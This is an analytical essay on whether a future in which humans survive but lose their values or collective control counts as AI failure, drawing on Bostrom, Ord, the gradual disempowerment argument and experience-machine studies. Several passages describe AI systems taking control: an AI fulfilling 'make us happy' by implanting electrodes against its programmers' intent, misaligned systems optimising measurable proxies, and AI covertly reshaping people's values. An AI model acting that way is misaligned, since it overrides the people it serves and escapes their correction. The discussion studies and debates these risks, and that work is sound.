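# Whether humans surviving while losing their values or agency counts as AI failure

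## What counts as failure when humanity survives

Many researchers hold that advanced AI carries an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or another loss humanity could never recover from. Public debate mostly concerns extinction. But an AI transition could also leave billions of people alive, perhaps richer and healthier than anyone is today, in a world that has lost most of what they cared about or whose course they can no longer change. People who work on this question disagree about whether that would be a failure and on what grounds, which is a matter of ethics as much as forecasting.

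### Four ways to survive

Biological survival means that humans continue to exist, whatever they value and whoever decides their future. Survivors can still lose their values, meaning that what they care about largely disappears from the world. This can happen because they stop caring about it or because something else shapes the world by other standards. They can also lose collective agency, which is humanity's ability to set and later change the goals that shape its future. Either loss can happen without the other, so there are four cases: survivors lose neither, only their values, only their agency, or both.

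| | Values kept | Values lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency kept** | People steer the future toward things they care about | People still steer, toward ends that people today would find empty |
| **Agency lost** | AI systems run the world and look after what people care about | AI systems run the world by alien standards, and people live on in it |

Few people would defend a future in which humans survive but lose both their values and their agency. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, call this "value extinction", where some form of humanity survives but an AI controls the future according to values that everyone alive today would consider worthless. The essay *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) takes power, creates a future of almost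 no value, and conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people have conserved giant pandas. Cases where people lose only one of the two are harder to judge. People might keep control but use it for wireheading, the direct production of pleasure without the things that normally cause it, or their values might drift. Or they might keep their values but lose control to a benevolent AI that governs them well.

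*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in general as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Humanity as a whole has no seat of authority and no stated objectives, so the paper defines control at that scale as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine what future humanity inhabits. In its example, scientists detected the thinning of the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, the ban took effect, and the layer began to recover. This case is a fair answer to the strong form of some writers' objection that humanity never controlled its course and so has no control to lose, though how much control humanity had is still open to argument.

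The word "reset" is important in this definition because a generation that chose an excellent goal for its AI systems but could never revise it would have exercised collective agency once and then ended it.

Personal autonomy, a person's capacity to direct their own life, differs from humanity's collective control over its future. Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to a particular party and level, and they treat individuals, organised groups and humanity separately. A conscript may have almost no say over his own day while the country he serves governs itself. In a world run by AI, a retired couple might freely choose their home, friends and religion even though no human, alone or with others, could change where civilisation was heading. Surveys of how free people feel would not detect that loss.

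### What the standard definitions count

*Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Most later definitions descend from this one. Bostrom sorted such outcomes into four kinds, and only one, the "bang", is a sudden disaster that wipes out intelligent life. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into posthumanity, his term for a civilisation of beings with far greater capacities than ours. In a "shriek", a posthuman civilisation arises but realises an extremely narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until the things people value have vanished or persist only in traces.

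A badly programmed superintelligence causes a bang if it kills everyone and a shriek if it takes over and carries out faulty goals, though the engineering mistake may be the same in both cases.

An event is not an existential risk merely because it is severe. Though a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be horrible, Bostrom classes it as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover. He also concedes that nobody can identify a shriek without first knowing what is desirable. For example, if a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people now alive, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because nearly all of them would be dead by then.

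His later definition made the value judgement explicit. As *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* records, it covers premature extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential "for desirable future development". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the 2013 paper that carries this definition, also replaced the colourful names. Besides extinction, it lists three outcomes that leave survivors, at least for a time: permanent stagnation, in which humanity never reaches technological maturity (roughly, the greatest feasible productive power and control over nature); flawed realisation, in which it reaches maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way; and subsequent ruination, in which it reaches maturity with good prospects but later destroys them.

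Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He pictures this as being locked into one of a bad set of futures: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation stands but has little or no value. He divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. An enforced dystopia is wanted by a few people, who impose it on everyone else, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. An undesired dystopia is wanted by nobody, but persists because no one can escape it by acting alone. For example, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a country where everyone must take electric shocks for eight hours a day and must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule, so all the citizens obey a system they hate. A desired dystopia is the hardest to classify as a failure because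 most people in it are content.

Each of these definitions makes failure depend on whether potential is permanently lost, not on whether people survive. Losing values counts directly, because a future without them has lost its worth, but whether losing agency counts depends on what happens next. If AI systems took permanent control and then filled the future with everything people care about, it is hard to see which of Bostrom's categories would apply.

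Someone who counts only extinction as failure rejects most of this framework. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, finds that writers use "existential risk" more often for the end of the species than in Bostrom's broader sense. The narrow usage is attractive because extinction is observable and people can recognise it without a theory of the good. Someone who thinks that catastrophe consists in people dying, and that unrealised potential harms no one, also has no reason to class a disappointing future with extinction.

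The narrow usage is much less attractive as a ranking of outcomes. It counts the panda world as a success, along with the permanent enslavement of everyone alive. Most people who favour it would surely say that such worlds are dreadful but should be called something else, in which case the dispute is about vocabulary. Extinction is also less clear-cut than it looks. In *Are existential risks just about humanity*, Convergence Analysis quotes Ord as saying that his focus on humanity is not meant to exclude successors to *Homo sapiens*. On the broad definitions, then, the species could disappear without an existential catastrophe if worthy successors carried on.

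### When is a loss of control permanent?

People routinely delegate decisions to machines, so a definition that called every such delegation a catastrophe would be useless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses a stricter test, under which surviving people are permanently disempowered only if humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and has no realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI, temporary delegation and temporary interruptions of control do not meet this test. To have meaningful influence, people need a practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. They do not need to supervise every action or understand every component.

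A legislature that still votes on the budget may therefore fail the test if its votes no longer have any effect and nobody could restore their influence. Handing the power grid, the hospitals and half the courts to AI may be compatible with passing, as long as the society could take them back.

Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction, irreversible civilisational collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints, and a future avoids existential catastrophe only if it avoids all three. Prosperity does not make up for a permanent loss of influence. Their scheme gives agency more weight than Bostrom's does, although they add that calling disempowerment existential still requires a judgement about which forms of influence matter and whose interests they represent. They include no separate endpoint for the loss of values. If humanity kept full control and used it to eliminate everything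 now thought worthwhile, it would avoid all three endpoints, but Bostrom would classify the outcome as a "whimper".

The test also requires strong evidence that a loss of control is permanent. Someone has to explain why every realistic way of regaining control has closed; failure to regain it by some date is not enough. This requirement is logically sound but uncomfortable for policymakers, because the explanation may become convincing only once it is too late to regain control.

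Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether to define existential catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value. The choice can affect when disempowerment counts as a catastrophe. Suppose an AI gains unbreakable control but has not yet decided what to do with it. The best futures are still physically possible, so in one sense no potential has been lost. But expected value may already have collapsed if the AI is unlikely to choose well.

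### Two outcomes in one survey question

The most widely quoted figures on AI risk combine extinction and disempowerment. In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. Others saw a version that attributed the outcome to human inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The group's 2022 survey produced the same two medians.

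News reports often wrongly present these numbers as the chance that AI kills everyone, but the question also covers disempowerment. A researcher who answers 10% may have only extinction in mind, or may think extinction almost impossible and disempowerment fairly likely. The phrase "similarly permanent and severe" also leaves each respondent to decide whether a comfortable life under AI rule is comparable to death, so two people with identical forecasts can give very different answers.

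### What disempowerment is worth

*Better Futures* (2025), an essay series by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, treats the value of the future as the chance of surviving multiplied by the value of the future if we survive. It calls the second factor flourishing and measures it as a fraction of the best feasible future. If, for illustration, survival is 80% and flourishing is 10%, the expected value is 0.08. Guaranteed survival would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02, while perfect flourishing would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72. On these numbers, the shortfall in flourishing is 36 times as large a problem as the shortfall in survival.

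"Surviving" here means avoiding any event that soon locks in a future of near-zero value. If a valueless superintelligence disempowers people without killing them, that counts as non-survival. A milder disempowerment, in which people live well and something of value remains, counts as survival with poor flourishing. Reasonable people will disagree about how close to zero the value must be for an outcome to count as non-survival.

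Treating existential catastrophe as a yes-or-no matter does little harm if nearly all likely futures are either excellent or worthless. Bostrom himself has said that the concept becomes less useful to the extent that plausible futures vary continuously in value. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that they do, and illustrates the problem with a choice about whether to form a world government. Forming one would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%, but would lock in more authoritarian control and lower the value of civilisation at all later times by 5%. If the free future is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the world government and 0.95 with it, yet a rule of minimising existential catastrophe would favour forming it.

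The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extinction is worth 0 and a free and flourishing future is worth 1. Comfortable disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose their influence over what happens, is worth some amount *d*. Plan A, perhaps a cautious programme that concentrates power in a few AI systems, gives a 10% chance of extinction, 60% of comfortable disempowerment and 30% of flourishing. Plan B keeps people in charge but gives a 25% chance of extinction, 5% of comfortable disempowerment and 70% of flourishing.

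Plan A is then worth 0.30 + 0.60*d*, and plan B is worth 0.70 + 0.05*d*. Plan A is worth more only if 0.55*d* exceeds 0.40, which requires *d* to be greater than about 0.73.

| Value of disempowerment (*d*) | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.675 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.725 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.745 |

Suppose plan A has a 10% chance of extinction and a 60% chance that humans survive but are disempowered, while plan B has a 25% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of disempowerment. Someone who counts only extinction as failure would pick plan A, which fails 10% of the time rather than 25%, but someone who also counts disempowerment would pick plan B, which fails 30% of the time rather than 70%. Both choices follow from the definition of failure, without any judgment about how bad disempowerment is. The definition also distorts survey answers, since a researcher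 who expected plan A's odds could honestly report a risk of either 10% or 70%.

The negative row is there because a world can be bad even if its humans are comfortable. Sotala and Gloor argue that some futures are worse than extinction, and that a large enough population could contain more suffering than all of Earth's history even if only a small fraction of its members suffered. If the AI systems in charge created suffering minds in such numbers, *d* could fall below zero without the human survivors noticing anything wrong.

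Even without hidden suffering, estimates of *d* can differ widely, partly because people disagree about whether value has a ceiling. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people, with war over and nature restored, and notes that by common-sense standards it has at least a significant share of the value of the best possible future. If value levels off somewhere near that point, a comfortable humanity under AI rule may already have most of the value that is possible, and *d* could approach 1. If value instead grows in proportion to the resources that go into good lives, a contented Earth matters very little compared with everything the AI does with the rest of the cosmos, and *d* could be near zero for the same human lives. Neither estimate subtracts anything for the loss of self-government itself, so people who think self-government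 matters for its own sake will want a lower *d*.

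## Surviving without what people value: lost consciousness, wireheading and value drift

On the broad definitions, a future that has lost what people care about is a failure even if nobody dies. It is harder to say which futures fit that description. A society without conscious beings is the clearest case, but humans have not survived in it. After wireheading or value drift, people are still alive and may be content.

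### Intelligence and wealth with nobody to benefit

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines "a Disneyland with no children", a civilisation full of structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today. No being in it is conscious or has a welfare that matters morally.

Bostrom had explained ten years earlier, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), how such a society could come about. The paper starts from mind uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a human mind into software. Uploads could copy themselves, and engineers might learn to split a mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload that needed its accounts done could then rent an arithmetic module instead of keeping up the skill itself. It could also rent a language module to phrase its thoughts and eventually an executive module to read its goals and run its affairs. Modules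 that followed a common standard would work together better, earn more and spread. Uploads that kept doing everything themselves would be like people who knit their own cardigans, and more efficient rivals would gradually displace them. In this scenario, consciousness disappears because minds that keep it earn less, even if nobody wants it to disappear.

Competition today is much less harsh, but Bostrom thinks this is temporary. Average incomes have risen because the economy has grown faster than the population. Uploads could double their numbers in days, which no economy could match. Without limits on copying, incomes would fall towards subsistence and small differences in efficiency would determine which uploads survived. In a milder scenario, the workers stay conscious but give up humour, friendship and art for endless drudgery, "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

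One objection is that roughly human-like minds may be the most efficient kind. If a mathematics module works well only with the language module it developed with, modules cannot be standardised and whole minds survive. Bostrom accepts that this is possible, but replies that human-type minds may be best only within the limits of biological brains, which software does not share. Another objection is that play, art and perhaps consciousness might survive as signals of quality, since evolution often favours extravagant displays, such as the peacock's tail, because they are hard to fake. Bostrom answers that much display serves sexual selection, which uploads would not need, and that an auditor who could inspect a mind directly could prove its quality with less effort. The displays that did survive might also be worthless, like the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their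 own wealth.

These replies show that nothing guarantees the survival of consciousness, which is all Bostrom claims, but not that its loss is likely. How likely it is depends partly on whether consciousness is a separable feature that competition could remove or comes with any sufficiently capable mind, and nobody knows which is true.

Humans also do not survive in the empty society, because living people are conscious and it has no conscious beings. Someone who counts only extinction as failure can therefore condemn it too. Bostrom does not object to machines replacing biological humans, provided the machines are conscious and their welfare matters. His case shows that intelligence and wealth are not enough to make a future good. *Ascended Economy?* (2016) illustrates the same point with companies. Algorithm-run banks lend to algorithm-run firms, which make goods for other algorithm-run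 firms. Together they build mines, railways and robot factories, and this activity would appear as a boom in economic statistics.

Bostrom notes that conscious beings with interests beyond work could lose the competition without dying out. Their numbers might even hold steady while their share of the world's population and wealth shrank towards zero. He calls this a disaster too, because their rivals would consume resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. That judgment again depends on whether value has a ceiling. If it does, ten billion happy people living beside an unconscious machine economy may have lost very little. They might even benefit, since Bostrom concedes that property-owning robots without feelings could leave conscious beings better off by enlarging the total stock of resources. The argument could instead rest on the premise that the machines would eventually take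 what the humans own. Bostrom doubts that people could prevent this forever, and if he is right, their survival is only temporary.

### Pleasure without its usual causes

Wireheading leaves people alive and conscious. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to "make us happy" and which achieves it by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of human brains. The AI may understand that its programmers meant something else, but it would take their intentions into account only if doing so helped it achieve its goal.

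People who have electrodes forced on them lose their freedom as well as their pursuits. To judge whether losing pursuits is bad on its own, we need a case where people choose the pleasure, such as the one in Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). In his thought experiment, neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. You choose the experiences in advance and, once inside, believe they are real. Others can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay out. Nozick expects readers to refuse for three reasons. We want to do things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and a body in a tank is neither brave nor kind. We also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

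In Nozick's 1974 version of the experience machine, the user comes out every two years to choose the next programme, while in his 1989 version the choice is for life. Nozick was not concerned with catastrophe, but the difference matters here because a society whose members came out every two years and could decide to stay out would keep the means of recovery, which a society that plugged in for good would give up.

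Nozick argues against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it. A hedonist can accept the machine and say that nothing has gone wrong for a user who is as happy as a person can be. Many hedonists add that people's usual reluctance to plug in is poor evidence against their view, because it comes from irrelevant worries and a preference for what they already have.

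Experiments give them some support. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 (84%) refused to plug in. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of the refusals were based on concerns the scenario rules out, such as the machine breaking down.

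In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine learning that their lives so far had been a simulation, and whether they would want to leave it. He gave each version of the question to only about 24 students. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% chose reality when told nothing about their real lives, 50% when told they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 13% when told they were in a maximum-security prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the 13% as the result of the reversed question without mentioning the prison, which makes the finding look much stronger than it was. The Monaco figure is more informative, since half the students turned down a real and luxurious life. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still attributes such answers to status quo bias and risk aversion. But leaving the simulation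 also means losing everyone you know, and wanting to avoid that is hardly a bias.

Weijers tried to remove the status quo from the choice altogether. His subjects advised a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine half far more. About 55% said Boris should choose the machine, compared with 16% who would enter Nozick's. Splitting Boris's past evenly between the two accounted for 12 points of the roughly 40-point gap, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for another 12, and clearing up distractions in the wording for the remaining 16. Weijers concludes that his version gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only mental states matter.

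His subjects may have valued reality but valued a large gain in pleasure more. Rowland tested this in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) by rewriting the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 told him to choose reality. When asked to explain their answers, only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, which weakens critics' objection that participants had no option to call the two lives equal. A better objection is that Boris gave up no happiness by choosing reality in this version. Even someone with only the slightest doubt about hedonism should then choose reality, so the result shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much.

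Whether people accept such offers also depends on what they would have to give up. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that brings pleasure but leaves perception of the world intact, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) found that 42% of 140 Americans thought they should accept a permanent place in a machine. When he told another group of 101 that their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, 68% thought so. If real choices followed the same pattern, each person who plugged in would weaken their family and friends' reasons to stay out, and a population could wirehead itself even if no one wanted that result.

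More recent work avoids science-fiction scenarios. In *Red or Blue Pill?*, Arrieta and Bolte (2023) registered an experiment in which participants choose on behalf of another participant, "Alex". Their choice can affect whether Alex gets what he prefers without changing his beliefs about it. Using this approach, Arrieta Zefferino found in *What You Don't Know May Hurt You* that about 42% of participants treated Alex's welfare as independent of his beliefs, 22% treated it as a matter of his beliefs alone, and 29% cared about both.

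The test closest to Bostrom's electrodes is a 2021 study by K. Inglis. She described a world in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that delivers a constant heroin-like high, with no simulated life, and asked whether this was a good future that we should want to achieve. Only 5.3% said yes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that describing a whole world may bring in moral judgements, which would distort an answer about what is good for an individual. That is a fair criticism if the topic is well-being, but moral judgements are relevant here because whether a future is a failure is partly a moral question.

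No survey can settle the matter, because people's preference for reality does not prove that reality is worth preferring. At best, its value is the most plausible explanation of their preference, and each bias that researchers find makes a rival explanation more plausible. Together, the experiments undermine the old claim that the experience machine refutes hedonism outright. They also suggest that few people are pure hedonists, and that many would give up some contact with reality for enough pleasure, particularly if they could keep their friends or had already lost them. Nearly everyone rejects a world of pleasure and nothing else, but people are almost evenly divided about a rich simulated life, so it would be rash to classify both simply as failure.

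### When values themselves change

People in 2300 might find wireheading delightful, and it is not obvious why our distaste should then count for more than their approval.

The economist Robin Hanson (2025) makes this point against writers who fear that AI will have alien values. His *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In his paraphrase, they argue that it is hard to predict what a mind will want in new conditions from the process that shaped it. It would have been hard to predict from natural selection that humans would enjoy ice cream or sex with contraception, and it is just as hard to predict from training what a powerful AI will want. Since joy and other valuable states of mind are rare among possible minds, they conclude that a future that belongs to AI will probably contain little value.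 Hanson replies that human descendants will also change through selection and cultural training, so the same reasoning would make their future worthless too.

Some people answer that AI will change faster, or that human desires are harder to change. Hanson expects culture to change human values quickly too, and he sees no reason to measure the change in calendar years rather than by how much the creatures involved experience. He also doubts that joy is rare.

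Hanson does expose a double standard. But someone who becomes convinced that human values will drift as far as AI values can either stop worrying about AI or start worrying about humans. Hanson himself worries somewhat about humans. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he calls it "shocking" that societies which hesitate to replace a telephone system will readily change their deepest values.

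It also matters which values drift. In an exchange that Lantz reproduces in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson's interlocutor says she would not mind coming to like different foods but would mind no longer caring whether she had food she liked. Asked for a change she fears, she suggests AIs that only want to make a profit, and Hanson replies that people already want profit. But people also want many other things, and the loss would be that those other things disappear.

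Another approach is to judge value drift by how it happens. Suppose a slaveholder's son hears the arguments for abolition, gets to know people who escaped from slavery, and changes his mind. He could explain the change to his younger self by giving the reasons that persuaded him. He could not do this if someone had drugged him into the same opinion, or if the opinion had spread only because the people who held it had more children. On this view, a change of values is a loss when the people who undergo it would reject the process if they understood it. They can accept the process without liking the result in advance, just as a grandmother may deplore her grandchildren's opinions and still accept that they reached them honestly.

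Many past changes in values would fail this test. In the exchange that Lantz reproduces, Hanson suggests that modern people have drifted back towards the ways of foragers, including democracy, promiscuity and travel, because wealth relaxed the pressures that once made strict farming values necessary. If he is right, nobody reasoned their way to some of the values that readers cherish today. The best reply is that a value can survive examination even if it didn't come from reasoning. Prosperity may have caused the spread of democracy, but there are also good arguments for democracy. This reply changes the test, though, because it puts less weight on how people came by their values than on whether they can still examine and revise them.

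The distinction matters in practice because AI can reason with people or influence them without their knowledge. In two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*) found that leading AI models persuade better than standard campaign advertisements. Those experiments measured political opinions, which people may revise without changing their deeper values. They provide little evidence about how a lifetime with such systems would affect someone's loyalties or sense of what makes life worthwhile.

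In an extreme version of what Ord calls a desired dystopia, an AI has altered people so that they love their subordination. If they are happy, a hedonist finds nothing wrong with their lives. Neither does someone who thinks a life goes well to the extent that it satisfies the person's desires, a view that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) contrasts with hedonism. On that view, the experience machine would be bad for most of us because we want to live in the real world. But an AI could also satisfy people's desires by changing those desires to match what it provides. Our horror at this proves little, on Hanson's argument, since earlier generations would have been horrified by us.

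The alteration fails the test of process, but only if we are careful about whose judgment we use. The altered people may well endorse how their values changed, because whoever redesigned them could have made them grateful for it. Their unaltered ancestors would object, but letting ancestors decide would allow every generation to veto the next one's values, and children born into the dystopia never had other values to lose. A better objection is that these people cannot reconsider their values. A monk may also love obedience, but he took his vows after years of reflection and can leave the order.

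Finally, suppose a whole society came to love obedience through open argument and stayed free to change its mind. This change would pass the test of process. Anyone who still called it a failure would have to say that subordination is bad for people whatever they think of it, much as Nozick insisted that contact with reality matters "whether or not we desire it".

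## Losing control without a takeover: the gradual disempowerment argument

Humanity could lose control without anyone choosing to give it up or any AI seizing it. Firms, governments and individuals would hand tasks to AI one after another because it did them better, until people had little influence over how society ran. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named this process in *Gradual Disempowerment* and made the best-known case that it could end in catastrophe.

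*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* traces the idea to *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), an essay in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes humanity "going out with a whimper". In his account, people train AI on things they can measure, such as reported crime or quarterly profit, because they cannot measure what they really want. The numbers keep improving while the world gets further from anyone's wishes, and people slowly lose the ability to correct it. The AI systems he describes are misaligned, meaning they pursue something other than what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control even if each system did what its designers intended.

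### Five premises and a conclusion

The 2025 paper makes six claims. Five of them are premises:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want today, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
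3. If AI makes the systems less dependent on people, both kinds of influence weaken and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will follow those incentives more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the rest.

"Gradual Disempowerment" concludes that if societal systems such as the economy, culture and states drift far enough from human interests, especially together, people will become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and that this would be an existential catastrophe.

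The argument assumes that AI will outcompete people in nearly every role, from wage work and management to art and companionship. None of its premises makes people's loss of influence permanent, so it also requires a reason to think they could not win that influence back.

### Why societies have needed people

According to the gradual disempowerment argument, societies have treated people tolerably well partly because they could not function without them. In the economy, firms pay people to work, and those people spend their wages on things they want, so firms profit by making those things. If AI does the work, people lose their wages, and firms can earn more by selling to other automated firms. A company that insists on human managers also loses business to one that does not.

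Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Citizens can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxes AI companies and polices the streets with machines has much less to fear from strikes or refusals. The position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a government to a rentier state, which lives on oil income and so needs little work from its citizens. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Citizens there live fairly well but have little say over who governs them, so the two countries are better examples of comfortable disempowerment than of destitution. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. That supports the paper's proposal to tax AI before governments lose their reasons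 to look after people.

Culture has depended on people too, because a custom or ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rejects much of the argument but accepts this point. He writes that once nobody needs human labour, a movement favouring human death or powerlessness would no longer put its supporters at a competitive disadvantage. AI could also produce most of the songs, news and arguments people encounter, and provide much of their company.

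A hypothetical bill requiring human managers in large firms shows how the three systems might reinforce one another. Companies that have profited from automation spend some of the profits lobbying against the bill. AI-generated media, which many voters prefer, make it look backward. The government gets little revenue from wages, so it loses little by disappointing workers. The bill fails, the companies grow richer, and the next such bill is even less likely to pass. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that each decision in such a sequence could be reasonable even though together they weaken the institutions people would need to reverse them.

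Davidson asked why three systems that start out fairly good would not help keep one another good. The answer has to be competition, which rewards whoever relies least on people and so pushes all three systems in the same direction.

It is hard to know how much of people's good treatment came from being needed. Slaveholders needed their slaves but still mistreated them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, accepts the argument but notes that many dictatorships have served people terribly while depending on their labour. People also don't always have to be useful to be treated well, since governments pay pensions to people who will never work again. A defender of the argument could answer that pensioners benefit from the leverage of workers, who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. No society has existed in which nobody had that leverage, so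 there is no historical evidence on whether law and decency would be enough without it.

### Richer, with less influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even basic needs.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an economy produces 100 units a year, with people doing 70% of the spending and firms and governments doing the rest. AI then raises output to 1,000 units, while the population stays the same and people's share of spending falls to 10%. People now consume 100 units instead of 70, so they are over 40% better off. But a business that ignored them would once have given up 70% of its possible sales, and now it would give up only 10%. Most of what the economy produces, including research and raw materials, now goes to other buyers.

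Now suppose that meeting everyone's basic needs, such as food, housing and heating, costs 35 units, nearly all of it for land and energy. Automated firms have 900 units to spend and want the same land and energy for data centres and factories. If land and energy prices triple, basic needs cost about 105 units, but people have only 100.

| | Before AI | After AI | After AI, with land and energy at triple the price |
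|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People's share of spending | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| People's spending | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of basic needs | 35 | 35 | 105 |
| Left for everything else | 35 | 65 | −5 |

Before the price rise, people are disempowered only in relative terms, and surveys would show very high living standards. Once prices reach about 2.9 times their old level, people can no longer meet their basic needs, even though their incomes haven't fallen. They account for too little of total spending to outbid the firms that drive prices up.

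Prices need not rise like this. A far richer economy would build many more power stations, which might make energy cheaper. Land is harder to add, but if people owned most of it, they would grow richer as its price rose. Whether comfortable people become poor therefore depends a good deal on what they own.

### Two reasons to call it a catastrophe

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives two reasons for calling the outcome an existential catastrophe, which rest on different kinds of support. The first is that disempowered people may eventually fail to keep themselves alive. Hedonists, democrats and those who count only extinction as failure can all agree that this would be terrible. Whether it would happen is an open forecasting question.

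The other reason applies even if living standards hold. People in the middle column of the table eat better than their grandparents did, but humanity has lost its potential in Ord's sense if it can never again decide its future. Calling this a catastrophe requires a premise about the value of control. Someone might value control only as protection, because people who lack it will eventually lose everything else. The argument then depends on a forecast again. Or someone might hold that control is valuable for its own sake, which no forecast can establish.

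Critics and defenders of the argument sometimes talk past each other because they have in mind different reasons why losing control would be bad. Showing that people would stay rich answers the worry about survival, but not the concern that self-government matters in itself.

### Would people really lose their influence?

In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen called the argument one of the smarter ones he had seen but remained "very far from convinced". He asked when humans were ever in control, an objection that the recovery of the ozone layer partly answers. He also observed that one person has almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet societies rarely unite to exploit law-abiding individuals. AI systems in China and America seem unlikely to collude against humans either. He expects "checks and balances forever", with cheap AI widely available and plenty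 of human owners.

Mowshowitz replies that the AI systems in the argument compete rather than collude, and that the competition itself pushes people out. He compares humanity's position to that of monkeys, who get no protection from the checks and balances among humans. Cowen's example of a lone individual is also less reassuring than it seems, because that person benefits today from laws and markets built for people in general, who together have plenty of leverage. Under gradual disempowerment, everyone would lose that leverage at once.

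A harder objection is that aligned AI would work for its owners. If everyone had a capable and honest assistant to manage their money and represent their political interests, people might have more influence than they do now. Mowshowitz thinks competition would prevent this, because an investor who approves every trade will lose to one who lets the AI act alone, so owners will gradually stop supervising their systems. Davidson agrees that owners will stop supervising them, but sees no reason why an unsupervised AI should stop earning money for its owner.

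Kulveit's *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* challenges the assumption that AI would work for individuals. Bureaucracies, states and corporations hold most power today, and individuals would have to take a lot of it from them before they could command the strongest systems. In online exchanges with Davidson, Kulveit and his co-authors put the problem as a dilemma. If a government's AI serves the government as an institution, officials will end up approving whatever it recommends. If it serves the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials would not see this coming and change the system's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people.

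The critics' strongest argument may be about ownership. Davidson reasons that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems earn wages, competition may drive those wages down to the cost of running a computer. If wages stay high, governments can tax them at more than 50% and give people the money. People's share of spending would then never fall to near 10%.

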